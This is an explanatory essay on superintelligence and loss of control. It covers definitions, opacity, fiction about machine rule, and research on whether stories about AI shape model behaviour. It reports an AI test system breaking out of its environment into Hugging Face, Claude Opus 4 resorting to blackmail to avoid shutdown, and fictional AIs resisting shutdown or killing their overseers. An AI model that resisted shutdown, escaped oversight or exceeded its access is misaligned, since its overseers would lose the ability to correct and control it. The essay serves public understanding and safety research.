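# Superintelligence that makes its own decisions beyond human knowledge and control

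## What it means for a machine to decide beyond human knowledge and control

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the concern about it focuses on systems that act on their own decisions, for reasons people cannot follow, and that people can no longer correct or stop. Writers have discussed machines taking charge of human affairs since 1863, and mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have treated the idea as a serious possibility since the 1950s. Many of them believe that nothing would guarantee an acceptable outcome.

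No known system fits the whole description, so the full scenario is still hypothetical. Some existing machines fit parts of it, and most of those parts are harmless on their own.

### What counts as superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this wording. The mathematician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms in the 1960s. Bostrom's definition concerns only performance. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that he deliberately left open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would have conscious experience.

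The other common wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition for a conditional ban, which describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or everybody working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build their own superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever pass the test.

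All three versions require broad ability. Bostrom used a separate term, "domain-specific" superintelligence, for programs that far surpass people at one thing. *AI as IA* gives the examples of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go.

This kind of breadth may not have a single measure. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that Bostrom seems to assume that intelligence has one dimension, along which every possible mind could be ranked. Genewein and colleagues offer a partial answer in the Legg-Hutter score, which puts every agent on one scale by averaging its performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. But the score is a theoretical device that they use only for orientation, and they concede that real systems may be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind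 on others. Even a system with a high score would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, since physical limits and the difficulty of some computations would still constrain it.

Whether anything meets these definitions came into dispute in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also mentioned clumsy robots, a weaker point because both definitions concern cognitive performance. His main objection holds because even a correct proof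 is evidence only of mathematical ability, and the definitions cover nearly all cognitive performance.

Bostrom had given a similar assessment in the summer. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares current systems to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of work, because they do not keep learning from experience. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute went further, telling CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. There is no agreed threshold for settling the matter, and researchers do not agree that any system has met either definition.

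### Autonomy, opacity and control

Superintelligence is a matter of ability. The scenario adds three further properties, and none of them follows from ability by definition.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its actions without a person approving each one. A thermostat, for example, has some autonomy. An agent, in the technical sense, is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, rather than only answering questions. Neither term implies free will or consciousness, and the objective may come entirely from people.

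Control is people's ability to direct, correct, stop and replace a system, and to reverse what it has done. Loss of control means that they can no longer do these things and have no clear way to regain the ability. It does not require an intelligent machine. A computer worm can spread until no one can recall it, even when any competent programmer can read its code.

A system is opaque when people cannot predict its actions, follow its reasons or check its results. It can be opaque in one of these ways but not the others.

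When a machine is better than people at a task, they almost inevitably fail to predict what it will do, as the chess example below shows. Failing to understand its reasons is a deeper problem. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a scheme for running river water over nearby surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lack the physics that explains why it works. Yudkowsky calls a system strongly uncontainable when it can succeed by means that people could not have invented and would not recognise as a solution if they saw them beforehand.

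Yet the same householder could switch the air conditioner on and feel the cold air. A result may be easy to check even when the reasoning behind it is too hard to follow. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof step by step against stated rules, which can establish that the proof is valid even if no human has yet understood it. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-open mathematical problems, checked in this way with the software Lean, before outside experts had given their verdict.

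Other results cannot be tested quickly. Suppose a system recommends a redesign of a country's pensions that will succeed or fail over forty years. If people cannot follow the reasons, they must either trust the recommendation or reject it, and if they trust it, they may learn that the redesign has failed too late to undo it.

### The chess engine

A chess engine is a useful case because it combines superhuman ability with one kind of opacity and no loss of control whatever.

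If a spectator could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue was going to make, the spectator could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than the machine cannot predict it exactly. This includes its programmers, who had to give up the ability to foresee its moves in order to build a player stronger than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", since one can run a second copy of the program to see its moves.

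The programmers nevertheless knew what Deep Blue was for. It chose moves by their estimated contribution to winning, and as it became stronger, an onlooker could predict the result of the game more confidently but the next move less confidently. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary rival called RandomBlue. If there are 20 legal moves and the onlooker has no idea which is best, the onlooker gives each a probability of 5%, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those same probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines, but the forecast of the result is very different, because a strange move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the onlooker failed to see, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

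A machine's superior skill can make it unpredictable only in domains complex enough for it to outperform people. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a person who knows the game can already play perfectly, so no machine can do better.

In the other respects, a chess engine is easy to oversee. It chooses its moves without anyone's approval, but it can act only on the board. Even a beginner can verify checkmate, although a strong player may struggle to explain a particular sacrifice. Anyone can switch the machine off, because its moves can't affect the power supply.

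### From the board to the full scenario

Now change the engine one feature at a time.

If the machine's competence extended to business, its owners might ask it to raise a company's profits. The rules of chess define exactly what winning is, and the game then ends. Profit has no final position, and it leaves out much that the owners presumably also care about, such as staying within the law. An observer may still predict that the machine will succeed, but only in the sense of scoring high on the stated objective. Such success does not ensure alignment, which is agreement between what a system pursues and what people intend or value. In chess, alignment is nearly trivial because checkmate is all anybody wants from the engine. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains that people could foresee that a misaligned superintelligence would reach its goal, but not the actions it would take on the way,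 and therefore not the harm those actions might do to other things.

So far the machine might only give advice, with a manager approving every step. The manager could refuse any step that looked odd, at some cost in profit.

The next step is access to the world, which lets the machine send messages, spend money and run software without approval. Yudkowsky observes that a novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Once a machine can act outside the game, people lose that assurance. In his deliberately absurd example, a program that can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a competent human turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent.

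A less absurd case was observed in July 2026, when an OpenAI system undergoing tests left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had set its goal, a benchmark score. As TechCentral notes, the system neither chose that goal nor built a successor, but nobody stopped the intrusion while it was happening because nobody knew about it. Control lapsed for some days before people regained it. This was a serious failure, but it was still some way short of loss of control as defined above.

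Finally, people might lose the ability to switch the system off. This could happen in several ways, and only some of them involve a machine that resists. One advantage of digital systems, according to Genewein and colleagues, is that people can copy them exactly, memories included, move them between computers and restore them from a backup. If a system could do all this for itself, cutting the power to one machine would do little to stop it. People might also keep the off switch but be unable to use it without serious harm, say because hospitals and power grids no longer ran without the system. According to the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the danger lies in future systems that could evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown, and present systems do not have these abilities at the level that loss of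 control would require. Experts disagree about how likely such future systems are.

A chess engine that could not be switched off would be a nuisance, but it would only keep playing chess. The inability to stop a system becomes dangerous when the system is also highly capable, has open-ended goals and has the means to act on them. One could then confidently predict that it would achieve its goals, which would be bad for anyone who wanted a different outcome.

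That forecast is less certain outside chess. People trust it in chess because the rules are closed and the engines have a long record of winning. No machine has a comparable record in politics or the economy, where missing information and physical delays would also hamper a superintelligence.

### What "not guaranteed" claims

The claim that the outcome is "not guaranteed to be acceptable" means that nothing in how people build, train, test or watch over the system ensures a good result. This is weaker than claiming that the result will be bad, or even that it will probably be bad, so someone who expects a very good future under superintelligence can still accept the claim.

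People often also make stronger claims. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT told the broadcaster that the probability of losing control in the next few decades was well above 50% if the race to build superintelligent robots was completely unrestrained. Each estimate needs its own evidence, because the two concern different events under different conditions and neither probability can be derived from the absence of a guarantee.

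In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people, mostly AI researchers and theorists, on the long-run effect on humanity of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, the 170 who replied gave a 24% chance of an extremely good effect, 28% of one good on balance, 17% of a roughly neutral one, 13% of one bad on balance and 18% of an existential catastrophe. They thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but far from guaranteed. The figures deserve little trust as forecasts, because 115 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and among the most-cited AI researchers the average for catastrophe was only 8%.

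The weak claim, that superintelligence is not guaranteed to turn out well, matters only in combination with the rest of the scenario. Nobody can guarantee that a new medicine or an elected government will turn out well either, and we do not usually forbid them for that reason. A society can live without such guarantees when it can notice mistakes and correct them, as when regulators withdraw a medicine or voters dismiss a government. Opacity makes a superintelligence's mistakes harder to notice, and loss of control leaves people unable to correct them. If people lose control, the system has to be good enough from that point on, and its makers would want some reason to believe that it is.

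### Unacceptable in what way, and to whom

The worst outcome is human extinction, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes two ways a superintelligent system might cause it. The system might have preferences that conflict with human existence, or it might not care about people and destroy them as a by-product of something else.

In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose for good the ability to decide their collective future or protect their own interests. How well they live depends on what the system happens to pursue, and they have no remedy if it treats them badly. The Future of Life Institute lists disempowerment among the harms people fear from superintelligence, along with economic obsolescence, losses of freedom and dignity, and extinction.

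In another possible outcome, people are healthy, safe and well supplied, but the machines make every important decision. This is also political disempowerment, since people could not change the arrangement if they wanted to. Those who judge outcomes by welfare alone may find little to object to, and may even prefer it to the way humans have governed themselves, while those who value self-government for its own sake will find it unacceptable however pleasant it is. No fact about the machine would resolve this disagreement, because it is about what matters in a human life.

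It also matters who judges the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in a September 2026 social media post quoted by CBS News that even success at alignment would produce superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". Such a system would be aligned and under control, and those few people may be delighted with it, but everyone else would have no more say than under a machine that obeyed nobody. In its petition, the Future of Life Institute asks for strong public support as well as scientific agreement on safety before anyone builds a superintelligence, which makes the public a judge of what is acceptable. That public cannot include people not yet born, who would live under the result for longest and might well approve of it if they grew up knowing nothing else.

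## Machines that rule in fiction, from 1863 to 1999, and what the stories get wrong

Most people first encounter the idea of a machine that governs people in a novel or a film. The fictional works below are not evidence of what a real system would do, but they shape what people imagine when a researcher raises the subject, and some of what they suggest is misleading.

The plots fall into four kinds. In stories of revolt, machines turn on the people they serve. In stories of literal obedience, a machine does what its makers asked and the result is terrible. In stories of benevolent rule, machines govern for people's good. In stories of indifference, the machine has no particular interest in people. Some works fit more than one kind.

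### Butler and the slow loss of control

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines evolve because people keep the designs that work and discard the rest, and that they evolve much faster than animals. Eventually, he argued, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

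Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would still need people to feed and repair them. He found even this benevolent sort of rule intolerable and called for war on every machine. In his letter, people lose control to machines that have no intelligence and make no decisions, by making one sensible purchase after another until they cannot live without them. If readers protested that giving up machines was impossible, Butler took that as proof that the servitude had begun.

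In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country where a treatise has persuaded the inhabitants to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. A rival scholar replies that machines are extra limbs, so people need not fear being governed by them. The Erewhonians keep control of their future by acting before any machine is a threat, but they give up most of their technology.

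### Revolt

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". His robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood. The factory makes them without feelings, so Čapek has to give them a reason to want power. Helena, a visitor, pities them and persuades a scientist to make some of them more like people. These robots resent their masters and want to be masters themselves, and all the characters understand this motive. The robots kill every human but one.

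In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a defence computer that the United States has put in charge of its weapons, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The survivors understand Skynet well enough to fight back and win. The plot begins only because the machines are losing and Skynet sends a killer robot back in time to murder the resistance leader's mother.

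In the Wachowskis' *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won. They keep people in capsules as a source of energy and occupy their minds with a simulated world. Most people do not know that machines decide anything, so the machines' rule is more thoroughly hidden than in Čapek's or Cameron's stories. The heroes find this unbearable, but their companion Cypher betrays them in exchange for a comfortable life back in the simulation. He cares only about how his life feels, and by that standard the machines' rule is acceptable.

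### Literal obedience

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles to prevent war, and seals it off so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two exchange mathematics that soon becomes too advanced for their makers to follow. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until they restore it. Colossus then takes over the world and puts an end to war.

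Colossus's makers understand its goal because they chose it, but they cannot change it because they deliberately removed every means of interfering with the machine. When they secretly try to regain control, Colossus watches them for a while and then kills enough people to end the attempt. It offers people lasting peace on terms they never agreed to, and threatens to kill them if they disobey.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke developed together as a film and a novel, is a less clear case. In Clarke's version, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, must give its crew accurate information but has orders to hide the mission's purpose from them. It cannot do both and begins to make mistakes. The astronauts cannot tell whether HAL is broken, mistaken or lying, and when they plan to disconnect it, it kills all but one of the crew. The survivor regains control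 by disconnecting HAL's memory by hand, which he can do because HAL is one machine in a room he can reach.

### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in 1947. Its main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household robots in a small town until a rival firm arrives with far better ones. These "humanoids" are small, black and very polite, and they follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They take over the work of the police and the banks for free, and Underhill is soon out of business.

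The humanoids apply the directive to everything. Driving could injure someone, so they do the driving. They forbid any activity that carries even a small risk of injury, and they watch everyone constantly to enforce this. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. His discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he built them to prevent another such war. Because he no longer trusted people, he made sure that no person could ever change the directive. He has since seen his mistake and tries to destroy the distant central brain that runs all the humanoids, but he fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of what he had been fighting. Underhill, terrified of the same treatment, assures them that he is happy too, and sits with folded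 hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

The humanoids explain every prohibition to anyone who asks, and the explanations are true. The fault is in their directive, which is a proxy objective, a target that stands in for what people want but omits part of it. The directive covers safety and contentment but leaves out freedom and having something to do. It also ranks protection above obedience, so an order to stop has no effect.

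### "The Evitable Conflict"

Isaac Asimov came to the opposite judgement three years later. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines plan the world economy in the mid-twenty-first century. War and unemployment have disappeared. The Machines obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Obedience to orders ranks second and self-protection third.

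Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about some small faults. There is too much steel, a canal is behind schedule, and a mercury mine is producing less than it should. The Machines should not make such mistakes, and their calculations have become too complicated for anyone to check. Byerley notices that members of an anti-Machine society hold posts at the places where things went wrong. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the society.

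The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has another explanation. If people had ignored instructions, she argues, the Machines would have noticed and allowed for it in their next answers, so the faults must be intentional. The Machines have extended the first law from individual people to humanity. Humanity would suffer badly if it lost the Machines, so they have to protect themselves. They arrange for their opponents to lose a little money or influence, but no more than necessary. They do not explain themselves, because the truth would hurt people's pride, which is also a harm.

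Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because its future had always depended on economic forces, the weather and the fortunes of war. She doesn't know where the Machines are leading people. She says it could be to a simpler, pastoral society or to something nobody has thought of, and she finds the prospect wonderful.

### Why the two authors disagree

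Williamson's and Asimov's machines both have orders to protect people, including from the results of inaction, and both put protection above obedience. Both act against the people who want to be rid of them, and neither can be voted out. They differ in severity, since Asimov's dissidents lose a promotion and Williamson's lose their memories. They also differ in what they count as harm. The humanoids consider injury and unhappiness, while the Machines somehow correctly weigh everything that matters to humanity.

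The Machines get it right because Asimov wrote them that way. Byerley can observe only unexplained errors, opponents who lose their jobs, and computers that do not give their reasons. He would see the same things if the Machines cared only about staying in power. Calvin rules this out because she trusts that the first law works as intended, but she has no way to check whether she is wrong. Sledge was just as confident in his directive, which worked as he had written it but not as he had intended.

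The two stories show how much depends on a definition of human good that nobody can revise afterwards, not whether machine rule would be good or bad. Williamson's story is more useful for judging claims of safety because it is a counterexample to the argument that a machine which reliably protects people from harm must be good for them. A single coherent case is enough to refute that argument, however improbable the case. But the story is not evidence of how often real engineers would make Sledge's mistake.

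Iain M. Banks tried to describe benevolent rule without this trap. In his novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), superintelligent computers called Minds run an interstellar society where nobody needs money or a job. Its citizens cannot follow the Minds' thinking, but they may take risks with their own lives, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave. Banks regarded the Culture as a utopia, but he also presented objections to it. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he thinks it has surrendered to its machines, and in *Excession* (1996) a group of Minds secretly provokes a war that it considers morally necessary. Other Minds expose the plot, which human citizens could not have done. The citizens depend on there being enough honest Minds, as people would under the present-day proposals for benevolent AI rule that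 Banks's books resemble.

### Indifference

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. The story has no villain, and the Machine has hardly any intelligence and no attitude towards the people it serves. A committee nominally governs, but in practice it adapts people to the Machine. Each engineer knows one part of it, and nobody alive understands the whole. The inhabitants are content with this, and some begin to worship the Machine. Then its repair system starts to fail, nobody knows how to fix it, and everyone who depends on the Machine dies.

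The computer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1973, expanded in 1981) is a true superintelligence. The American military builds it to plan strategy, but it refuses because the subject does not interest it. Instead, it gives lectures on evolution and the limits of human reason, simplified for its audience, and eventually stops talking to people. The project wastes public money but does little other harm. However, the builders have no influence over what the computer comes to care about, and the outcome is tolerable only because what it wants does not interfere with people's lives.

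### What a plot requires

A story needs an opponent whose motives the audience can follow, a struggle long enough to fill the time, and some chance that the heroes will win. The revolt stories have all of these, but the contrivances that supply them are easy to see. Čapek had to add resentment to robots that had none. Skynet has to be powerful enough to destroy civilisation but weak enough to lose to the survivors. The machines of *The Matrix* would have to put more energy into feeding people than they could get out of them, but the plot depends on the machines keeping people alive in capsules.

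The scenario that worries researchers does not require machines to hate people or wage war on them. Later sections test the argument for it. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, even though the engineers have nothing against ants. A system far more capable than people would have little reason to start a fight it might lose, so there might be no war. People might also give up control gradually and willingly, as in Butler and Forster. Nor would a computer have to "wake up", since none of the definitions of superintelligence mentions self-awareness.

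Fiction writers also struggle to portray a mind beyond human understanding. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge recalled that when he proposed a story about a person of superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Predicting Deep Blue's moves presents the same difficulty. Most authors therefore portray the machine as a clever human with a metallic voice. Lem got around the problem by having Golem talk down to its audience and then fall silent.

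### Fiction as evidence

The argument against reasoning from such stories goes beyond their inaccuracies. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it, because they would be no fun to watch, even if that outcome is likelier than a heroic victory over robots. Correcting for this bias would not be enough to make stories a sound basis for forecasts. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit to not knowing, but an author has to choose one sequence of events and fill it with detail. Every added detail makes the whole story less probable, even as it makes the scene more vivid.

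Yudkowsky's main point is that evidence should determine which possible futures we ask about. Suppose that singling out one future from all the possible ones takes 100 bits of information, the equivalent of 100 yes-or-no answers. Somebody with 98 bits of evidence has narrowed the field to four candidates and may reasonably ask about each. Somebody who begins by asking whether AI will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the 98 bits and taken a candidate from a film. The numbers are only illustrative, and the error does not depend on them. People who don't believe the film can make the same error. Yudkowsky observes that they treat it like a historical precedent, as if the war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet. He caught himself defending a claim about brain implants by explaining that a character in one of Vinge's novels had lost most of his equipment.

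In "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality" (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their humanity in the process, hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete, hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then have no use for one another, and hope for power over others but fear a machine uprising. In their account, whether people feel the hope or the fear depends on whether they believe they are in control. "With Folded Hands" is an example, since the humanoids provide exactly the ease that people wanted.

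Cave and Dihal also surveyed the British public with Kate Coughlan in "Scary Robots" (2019). A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Of eight common narratives about AI, only the two about easier and longer lives caused more excitement than concern. The survey suggests that anyone who discusses AI risk in public is talking to people who already have some ideas about it. It does not prove that films caused the concern, since people may watch such films because they are already anxious.

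A claim's resemblance to a film is no more evidence against it than for it. Yet people often treat "that's just *The Terminator*" as a refutation, and Yudkowsky notes that making people begin by refuting that film would be one of the most effective ways to skew the debate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio once complained that the *Terminator* films misrepresented how AI systems are built. He was right about the films, and he later became one of the best-known scientists to warn of losing control of AI. I. J. Good also thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. When a claim resembles a story, it is reasonable to ask whether the person making it has any grounds for it apart from the story.

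### Stories as training data

Stories about machines can now influence machines, because large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, learn from text that includes a great deal of fiction about hostile AI. A company first trains such a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then trains it to behave as an assistant (post-training). A model that has learned how AIs usually behave in stories might behave the same way when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Several groups have now tested for it by observing how models behave, though these models are well short of superintelligence.

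The best-known claim that science fiction has influenced AI behaviour comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company published tests in which a model read a fictional organisation's emails and discovered that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wrote in the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), that Claude had "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour. The headlines of Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) left out "most likely".

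Kutasov and colleagues think that Anthropic's post-training had covered conversations but not situations in which a model uses software tools on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and played the part. One piece of evidence is that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The researchers then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail, and bad behaviour became rarer. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of such stories and of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

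This is good evidence that admirable stories help. It is much weaker evidence that hostile stories caused the bad behaviour, because the researchers never tested the effect of removing them, and a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. The researchers also used a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas. These contained no fiction, yet they reduced the rate of bad behaviour to about 1%, averaged over blackmail and two similar tests. The original test was itself a story written for effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that its purpose was to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people".

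Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did vary the text in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including characters such as HAL. The other two had the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They had based the artificial documents only on the "article" questions, so that the "textbook" questions could test whether any effect carried over. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

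| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first two columns support the hypothesis, though the hostile documents made no difference on the textbook questions. Oddly, in the last column, for which the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on extra hostile documents did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the hostile documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm remained after post-training, at 42 to 43%.

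These results don't show the effect of fiction alone. The filter also removed news and safety research, and the artificial documents included research papers and textbook chapters as well as passages of science fiction. In a separate trial, Tice and colleagues used only stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and these helped far less than the documents about specific dilemmas. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. Tice and colleagues' explanation is that novels are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story to a question about sabotage. The models were also far less capable than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting.

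A larger test, reported in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* in March 2026, weakened the case. Researchers took a model the size of the company's o4-mini and trained versions of it on 230,000 of the same documents, either those about good AIs or those about bad ones. They then trained the versions to reason about mathematics and code, as a company would for a commercial model, but left out safety training. The expected differences appeared on the multiple-choice dilemmas, though they were smaller than before. In realistic conversations and tasks, the two kinds of training made no consistent difference. In a blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both behaved better than a model trained on neither, which is hard to explain if hostile stories cause blackmail. OpenAI cautions that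 it tried only one kind of document, and perhaps too few of them.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project had already judged that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does. The OpenAI experiment fits that view. Anthropic's account suggests an exception for situations that post-training does not cover, and a system with new abilities would presumably meet many of those. Hostile text probably affects how models behave, but nobody has shown that fiction in particular is responsible. Even in the experiment most favourable to the hypothesis, removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers to 31%, while leaving it in and adding good examples reduced them to 9%.

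## From warning to scientific thesis, 1951 to 1993, and where it stands now

In Butler's account, machines took over because people came to depend on them. From 1951, a handful of mathematicians argued instead that machines might take over by coming to think better than people do. Their texts contain arguments and forecasts but hardly any evidence, because the computers of the time could do so little. Direct measurements of whether AI is speeding up its own development are very recent, and the most important ones date from 2026.

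### Turing's forecast

Alan Turing (1951) predicted in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human intelligence. Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. He presented the paper on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme.

Turing's two reasons were that machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. A human expert takes decades to train and then dies, but a machine could keep what it had learned and pass it on. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He made the argument in only a few sentences and did not explain how the machines would take control.

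Yorick Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes another talk from the same year, in which Turing was less definite. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which assumes that people would recognise such moments. He thought that humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

### Wiener on acting too late

Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked that assumption in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

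Wiener argued that even if people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did, their criticism may come too late to make a difference, because the machine can act much faster than they can work out what it is doing. In the same way, a driver with working brakes may see a wall too late to stop. Wiener was answering the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which many took to mean that they could always step in and change what it was doing.

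People therefore need to know in time that they should intervene, as well as have the power to do so. Wiener compared the lack of this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because their limbs send back no information about their position. He also imagined a bottle factory with no intelligent machines, programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could stop it at any moment, but he goes bankrupt because he realizes six months too late that he should.

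Wiener's evidence came from programs that played draughts (checkers) on IBM computers. Each program scored possible moves on features such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It then reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight of each feature to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener argued that the programmer no longer understood many of the steps by which the machine reached its decisions.

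Norbert Wiener expected people to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. This example was part of his wider warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose, and later arguments about the goals of AI descend from that warning.

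A weaker part of the article compares machines to slaves. Wiener observed that slave-owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But people have interests of their own before they are enslaved, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any.

### Samuel's reply, and who was right

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known of these draughts programs, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. In his view, anyone who denied this had to believe either in magic or that human will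 was an illusion.

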